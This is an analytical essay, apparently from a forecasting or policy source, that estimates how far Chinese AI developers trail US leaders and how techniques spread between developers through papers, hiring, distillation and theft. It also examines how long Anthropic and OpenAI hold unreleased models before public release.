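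Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged the leading US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Later estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* raised the possibility of a nine-month lag.

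That last number is the weakest of them because it is a forecast that depends on American companies stopping Chinese ones from training on their models' outputs, and Tom's Hardware does not say who made it. The article also presents Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months as a general gap, although Epoch measured only cyber ability.

Tom's Hardware cites firmer evidence from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. Some of the apparent widening of the gap since the summer therefore comes from the new method.

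Percentages and months can disagree even when both are correct. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so a percentage gap shrinks as models approach the top. Under the ECI formula, suppose that the follower always trails by the same amount of capability, so that slope × capability gap = 1:

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Follower behind by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 46% |
| 88% | 73% | 17% |
| 98% | 95% | 3% |

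The follower's deficit falls from 46% to 3% even though it has not caught up at all. If the leader improves at a steady pace, the lag in months also stays the same. This may explain some of the narrowing that Bloomberg Intelligence reported.

El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Businessweek experiment in which seven Chinese and American models built the same online coffee shop. Most scored 100% for working functions, but prices ranged from $4.08 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max to $48.99 for Claude Fable 5. The Chinese model has caught up for this kind of work, but a task that most of the models complete perfectly can't show which of them is more capable.

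The choice of tests matters as much as the unit. GLM-5.2 has a lag on at least four measures, two of them from AISI:

| Measure | Closed model at about the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |
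| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |

yaroslavvb (2026) gives the Artificial Analysis figure in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and cautions that it measures the lag in reaching GLM-5.2's level, not the distance to the frontier. Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher on the same index.

Kimi K3 looks even better on that index, where scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 on the ECI. One reason is that 58% of the index consists of short programming problems and tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar emphasis, with 24 on agents or vision and none on advanced mathematics. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro, so a model can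 catch up in everyday programming while remaining seven months behind in mathematics.

Estimates of the lag also differ because they are made on different dates. The lag grows daily between releases and drops suddenly when a lagging developer releases a strong new model. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table was Qwen3.7-Max, whose score the leaders had passed 7.1 months earlier. Moonshot announced K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. Two estimates made that week could therefore have differed by almost three months. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten K3, so the lag had grown back to 5.9 months.

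The best-supported estimate is that the leading Chinese companies are four to seven months behind the leading American ones in general ability in 2026, and the lag is probably longer on private tests. Access to chips and to American models' outputs could widen or narrow the gap. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, points out that evaluations over the previous year consistently showed Chinese models behind, while commentators kept describing China as catching up. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* attributes this partly to anxiety about losing a race, which makes people seize on whatever evidence fits that fear.

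### Milestones that several developers reached

Another way to measure the gap is to pick one achievement and see how long a second developer takes to match it. This avoids averaging different tests into a single number, though it leaves only a few cases.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within two days of each other that their models had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems. The competition takes place once a year, so the two-day gap reflects its schedule as much as the companies' progress. A company whose model reached that level in April would have appeared no further ahead than one whose model reached it in July.

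Hacking ability in April 2026 is a better case, because no shared event fixed the release dates. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, on 23 April. AISI counted both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. It declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

Reasoning models are the most informative example, because they depended on a change of method as well as more computing power. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025, with a higher ECI score. Epoch AI's table lists a reasoning model from Google on 21 January and one from Anthropic on 24 February. Four companies in two countries had made the change within five and a half months.

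That is far quicker than the 20-month average gap between first and second in the example of four separate searches. But these followers knew from September that the approach worked, and they could use OpenAI's model while they built their own.

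## Do unreleased models hide a larger lead?

Release dates show when customers could first use a model, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had an unreleased model that did better on the company's own measurements than anything it had released. Anthropic's figures suggest that the public gets a given level of ability between six weeks and four months after the company does. That delay is long enough to change which of two close rivals is ahead, but far too short to hide a lead of years. Outsiders can't rule out a longer delay at a company that publishes nothing.

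### Why a finished model may stay inside the company

Some models are worth more to their developer as tools than as products. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus for late 2024 and never released it. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Anthropic had finished the model and used it to write training data and grade answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Keeping the larger model internal would have made commercial sense, because large models cost more to run. Anthropic was charging $75 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. Bloomberg reported only that the timetable had slipped, so SemiAnalysis may be wrong. If it is right, comparisons of released models leave out one of the strongest models of 2024.

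Developers also hold models back because they think the models are dangerous. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it did not know what people might do with the model, then released it six months later, as Romero (2026) recalls in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*.

Holding a model back distorts the comparison only if companies do it for different lengths of time:

lag between the models = lag between the releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

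If the leader releases a model four months after finishing it and the follower releases one month after finishing, a two-month lag between releases means the follower finished its model five months later. If both wait four months, the lag between releases equals the lag between finished models.

### The four months of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it would not offer the model to the public. Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and anyone with access could have used it to attack that software. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had at first withheld entirely from the public. About 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access through a closed programme called Project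 Glasswing, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. In May, Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* reported that Anthropic's own staff could use it too.

The delay was longer than it looked in April. On 21 October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company first had Mythos-class models in February. It made them generally available in June, after building stronger safeguards against hacking. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes the post. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on it, he had not disclosed the February date before.

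Amodei had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large, because he was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned whether Anthropic put safety ahead of winning. Glasswing's partners could judge the model from April, but the February date depends on Anthropic's word.

OpenAI was close behind by any count. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the Pro version's ECI score was about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. Which company was ahead depends on the date chosen for Anthropic:

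| Date used for Anthropic | Compared with OpenAI's release on 23 April |
|---|---|
| First had Mythos-class models, February | Anthropic ahead by 54 to 81 days |
| Announced Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic ahead by 16 days |
| Released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, 9 June | OpenAI ahead by 47 days |

The top row compares the date when Anthropic had a model with the date when OpenAI released one. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before 23 April. If it had the model for 8 to 12 weeks before releasing it, Anthropic's lead in February disappears. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already described a large new pretrained model, code-named Spud, to Big Technology around the time of the Mythos announcement, but he didn't say when OpenAI had finished it.

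Benchmark scores also suggest that the lead was small. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz describes how the writer Ramez Naam tried to put Anthropic's internal scores on Epoch AI's public scale. Naam found that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the exercise meant much. Mowshowitz thought the comparison with OpenAI was sound, but he saw Mythos as a break from Anthropic's own earlier trend.

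Big Technology asked whether Anthropic's warnings of danger were marketing, or a cover for not having enough computing power to serve the public. The answer matters for judging the company's motives, but it doesn't affect the lag. Anthropic had Mythos-class models about four months before it offered them to the public.

The delay reduced Anthropic's lead in the market but not whatever lead it had in the laboratory, because its researchers kept working with Mythos while the public waited. In his second essay on slowing AI development, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

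Developers further back took longer. In April, Romero expected three to five companies, all in the United States, to be able to build something like Mythos within a few months. By early October, about six months after the Mythos announcement and eight months after Anthropic first had such models, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

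### The two companies' internal figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a kind of data that developers normally keep secret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* charts the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, along with one internal model that it had not released. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss averages the result over N tokens:

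loss = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability given to the correct token)

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 37%. A loss of 0.73 means about 48%.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it then barely changed for almost three years, until GPT-5.2. By November 2026 it had fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the internal model.

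Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast as before. At that pace, the difference between the internal model and Astra is worth a little over two months:

0.029 ÷ 0.156 per year = 0.19 years, or 2.2 months

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. His charts include three unreleased models and give most models a score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values:

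| Model | Date in 2026 | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(AECI includes private benchmarks and runs higher than the public index, on which Fable 5 scored 162.5.)

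This table allows two estimates of the holding time. The first uses release dates. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a score between those of the unreleased models of August and September, so Anthropic had a model as capable between six weeks and a little over three months earlier. The second uses the pace of improvement. Anthropic's released models gained 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or 1.9 a month. The best unreleased model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which is 3.6 months of progress at that pace.

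### Comparing the curves

Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 are not comparable, because each company tests on its own data and some text is much easier to predict than other text. A model may also do unusually well on its developer's code if it trained on similar code.

The companies also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one company's software cuts the page into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 800 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.5 and 0.625, although neither model is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan himself warns that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also said different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

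The shapes of the two curves are easier to compare, because changing the units can stretch a curve or shift it up or down but doesn't change the date at which it bends. Both curves fell slowly until 2025 and faster in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.012 in the year to mid-2025. In the seven months from April to November 2026, it fell by 0.013 among released models, or by 0.025 with unreleased models included.

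OpenAI's curve bends more sharply, partly because its pretraining had stalled for so long. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes that pause to a shortage of chips for much larger training runs and to developers finding cheaper ways to improve their models. A sharp bend can therefore come from a company resuming work it had neglected, so it doesn't show that the company has taken the lead.

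Even the shapes may be unreliable. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan gives examples from both companies, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* also reports:

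| Model | Loss, on its developer's own data | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in ability because OpenAI trained it with far more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores 12 points lower. Someone who saw only the losses would have wrongly picked GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's strongest model.

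The same mistake is possible with unreleased models. Anthropic's internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower AECI score. OpenAI published a loss for its internal model but no measure of its ability. The model may not yet have been better than Astra at most tasks if OpenAI had done little reinforcement learning on it by November, but with a great deal it could have been far better than its loss suggests.

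### One hidden leader or several hidden models

In November, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's charts and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. At Anthropic's pace, three points take about seven weeks to gain. The true difference may be smaller, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal settings and OpenAI's models in the settings available to the public. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 9.9 points above Astra, which is more than five months of progress at the same pace. But this compares an unreleased model with a public one, and Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

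People inside the companies can easily overestimate their lead, because they know their own unreleased models but see only what their rivals have released. If two companies had identical models and waited equally long to release them, each could sincerely believe it was several months ahead. Amodei's "several-month model lead" may be partly an estimate of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that the hidden lead is growing. Anthropic's best unreleased model was 1.2 points above its best released one in August, 4.4 in September and 6.9 in November. These are only three comparisons, and the scores are uncertain by a few points, but the November gap is notable because Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2. In its review of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024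 and most of 2025. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting acceleration. Anthropic has said that it will hold back some newer models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

The evidence that hidden models are similar is stronger, at least for the two leading companies. Both had an unreleased model in November 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, after four months of working with Mythos-class models, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points on the public ECI. A company with a large and lasting hidden lead should eventually release a model far better than its rivals' models, unless it chooses not to sell its best models. Neither company had released such a model by November.

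Unreleased models probably matter more for the gap between this pair and everyone else. The leading Chinese companies' releases trail the American leaders' by four to seven months. If the Chinese companies release models as soon as they finish them, while the American leaders wait six weeks to four months, the lag between finished models is about 5.5 to 11 months. Nobody has published how long Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek hold finished models before release, so the correction could also be close to zero. Google has not published a comparable loss curve, and it could have an unreleased model that would change the order at the top.

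### What disclosure would settle it

The simplest improvement would be for companies to test their base models on the same text, written after all the models had finished training, and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. This would make the losses comparable, but it still wouldn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning.

To find out who is ahead, an outside tester would have to give each company's best internal model the same tasks and the same amount of computing power, and learn when each company first had its model working. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could do this. The evaluators could publish the lag in months without revealing how either company built its model. They would need freedom to publish, since Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered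 most to METR's conclusions about risk.

Rules that cover only very large training runs would miss many of the relevant models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws.

Outsiders can't easily check the dates developers give. Anthropic said in November that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches objects that nobody else had seen the original schedule or would see the new one. Its author still believes that some delay took place, because Anthropic also reported one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A similar legal duty to report when a company first uses a new frontier model internally would make it much easier to trust claims about how long companies hold models before release.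 The companies would lose some secrecy, and Pachocki acknowledged that even OpenAI's loss curve gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

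## How do new techniques spread from one developer to another?

A technique can reach a rival through published papers, reconstruction, staff who change jobs, a model's own outputs, or theft. How fast it spreads depends largely on which stage of training it changes. Developers can apply a new method for the last stages to a model they already have, sometimes within weeks, but a method that needs a new pretraining run takes months to copy. American companies made several of these routes harder to use in 2026. It is too early to tell whether their rivals have fallen further behind as a result.

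### Publication and open weights

When a developer publishes a paper, all its rivals can read it the same day. For example, DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes relatively little compute and grades each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. Any developer could test it immediately. But papers usually leave out the training data, most of the failed experiments and many of the small settings that make a large training run work.

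An open-weight model gives rivals its abilities, whether or not they understand how its developer produced them. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that soon after Z.ai released GLM-5 in early 2026, other people had compressed it into a version that runs without an internet connection. The weights don't include the data or code that produced them, so a company that downloads a model must still learn how to build the next one. Licences can also limit how a model is used. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies whose services have more than 700 million users to ask permission.

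Openness helps leading developers as well as those behind them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the largest companies still follow the academic literature and can copy whatever their smaller rivals release. Some published methods, including the transformer, save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs, so they most benefit the companies that already have the most compute.

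### Reconstruction after a rival's success

Once one company has shown that a technique works, others can invest in it with much less risk. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-documented case. DeepMind showed its results at a prediction contest in late 2020, and a small team of academics built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. They knew in outline that DeepMind's design went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a three-dimensional structure, and that it used attention, the transformer's way of relating different parts of its input. They did not know the detailed architecture, the error measures used in training or DeepMind's other training innovations.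 DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

RoseTTAFold, the copy, was somewhat less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, it scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, according to figures that Epoch read off a chart. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, but that estimate depends on whether the academics used their chips' faster matrix units. They trained for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100s, and if they used those units at the 30% utilisation that Epoch assumes, the total would be almost 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or twice AlphaFold 2's. The case therefore shows that outsiders could recover most of a result from an outline, but not that they used less compute to do it.

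### From o1 to R1

OpenAI revealed the general idea behind its first reasoning model when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out a chain of thought, or working, before its answer. It published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer, along with a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It did not explain which problems it had used, how it had graded the attempts or which learning algorithm it had chosen. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI said it hid the full version partly to protect its competitive advantage.

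DeepSeek had to find a grading method that worked. Its R1 paper describes two failed attempts, one using a second model to grade individual steps of the reasoning and the other using a search method similar to those in programs that play board games. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler approach. It gave its existing base model, V3, problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. The resulting experimental model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek started training R1 on several thousand worked examples and then added further rounds of training.

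DeepSeek already had a strong base model and had published GRPO months before o1 appeared. It therefore had to rediscover the recipe for reasoning, but not everything around it. It showed a preview well before the full R1 came out in January 2025, and other companies were also quick:

| Developer | First public reasoning model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 |
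| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview, 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 165 |

Anthropic comes last here, at 165 days, but Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the 165 days on things other than working out the basic method. Its true lag behind OpenAI was still longer than two weeks, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

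Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. This tenfold difference looks like the saving from going second, but most of it has another cause. A standard approximation for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

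About four-fifths of R1's compute went into the base model, before DeepSeek taught it to reason. Epoch's figure for o1 likewise assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in the later stages. The tenfold gap in compute between R1 and o1 is therefore mainly a gap between their base models, and we can infer little from it about how much compute either company used to teach reasoning.

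OpenAI has offered another explanation for DeepSeek's speed, alleging in a memo to American lawmakers that DeepSeek trained its systems on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek denies that R1 learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though it accepts that its base model was trained on AI-generated text from the web. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek copied it wholesale. Other groups also soon repeated the basic R1-Zero experiment on smaller models and found that reinforcement learning could produce similar behaviour, which supports DeepSeek's account.

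### People who change employers

Researchers who move to a competitor know things that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed and what their old employer planned to try next. Trade-secret law forbids them to take code or data, but California, where many leading American developers are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements. How fast knowledge spreads this way is hard to measure, because companies don't disclose what their recruits have taught them.

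Meta's experience suggests that hiring knowledgeable people is not enough to close a gap quickly. In mid-2025, the company recruited heavily from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals for its new superintelligence laboratory. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In September 2026, Meta's best model was still about six months behind the record. Even if new staff know what to do, they must build their own training systems and wait for training runs to finish.

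Staff moves may help the leaders more than the followers. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for local prices, the American salaries are still around twice as high. Some researchers move from richer companies to poorer ones, such as from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, but others move the other way. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

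### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can distill those models too, and can start collecting outputs on the day a new one comes out. It can then use the outputs to train a model it already has, which avoids another round of pretraining.

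DeepSeek showed how much ability can pass from one model to another this way. It used 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens in all, to train smaller models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. Epoch compares several of them with R1:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
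| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B model kept 97% of R1's score on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and 87% of its score on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The size difference is also much larger than the table suggests, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses only some of them for each token. The 1.5B model still did well on MATH but lost most of R1's science ability. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A follower that reported only its MATH score would seem to have copied much more of R1's ability than it had.

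Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A company that distils a rival's model would usually still have to build the practice tasks and run that training itself.

### The accusations over Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid this use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for each company. Lambert has suggested 10,000 tokens per exchange as a rough average, which gives the totals in the last column:

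| Company | Exchanges, at least | What it wanted from Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agents, programming, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming, use of software tools | 130 billion |

DeepSeek's share of the exchanges contained less than half as many tokens as the 4 billion it used to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's share was more than 30 times as large as that 4-billion-token set. Volume is only a rough guide to value, because some of the exchanges may have been useless for training, and DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, which takes few tokens.

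Anthropic says that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It also says that it caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This evidence is specific, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also claims that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. That is harder to establish, because it requires knowing how good the Chinese models would have been otherwise. Anthropic uses this claim to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

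According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusations in a longer argument about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

The dispute became diplomatic in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips, including through Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The Chinese government had called earlier American complaints of this kind groundless.

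US officials accused Moonshot of IP theft, claiming that it had distilled Fable to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him, along with researchers who objected that officials had offered no proof and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Moonshot had not commented officially when ASCII.jp covered the accusation in *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026).

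Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but a weaker one to the claim that Moonshot used Fable at all. Epoch AI dates Fable's release to 9 June and K3's to 16 July, a gap of 37 days rather than 15. Either gap is too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, but could be long enough to add new data in the last stages of training. MiniMax had needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model. Moonshot could also have used outputs from older Claude models.

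Other evidence against Moonshot is suggestive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a meaningful share of answers. But a model can pick up the name from web pages full of Claude's writing, and Epoch AI has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained Claude on data from DeepSeek's models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counted one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. That makes it more plausible that somebody collected Fable's outputs before then, but not that those outputs explain K3's ability.

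### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would be faster than any legal route, since the thief would have the leader's model on the day of the theft. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fit on an ordinary hard drive, taking up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. The thief could read the model's complete reasoning and use it to generate as much training data as the thief's own chips allowed, and the owner could not stop this by closing accounts.

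If the leader released a successor four months after its weights were stolen, the thief would be behind again unless it had learned to make its own improvements. Stolen methods would stay useful longer because they would also help with later models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

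### Can copying make up for ten times less compute?

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined. Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether companies in their position could make up the difference by innovating, copying or distilling. Each approach helps only to the extent that it raises the follower's efficiency more than the leader's:

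effective gap = compute gap × leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain

If both developers adopt a method that doubles their efficiency, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. But if distillation makes the follower four times as efficient without helping the leader, the effective gap falls to 2.5-fold.

Innovation is the only one of these approaches that could take a follower past the leader, but Epoch doubts that companies with little compute innovate faster. Scarcity pushes them to take risks on methods that save compute, but testing a method also takes compute, and developers spend most of theirs on experiments. OpenAI and Google produced many of the largest advances, including reasoning models.

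Copying other companies' methods saves some of those experiments, but evidently not most of them, because MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by technologically similar firms raised a firm's market value by 2–3%. Market value is a poor measure of AI capability, but an effect of that size gives little reason to expect copying to offset a tenfold disadvantage. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving.

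Distillation favours followers most clearly. Results from the Qwen models suggest that it can reduce the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch distrusts such a large gap between tests, so it also considers broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, although distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models they derive from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

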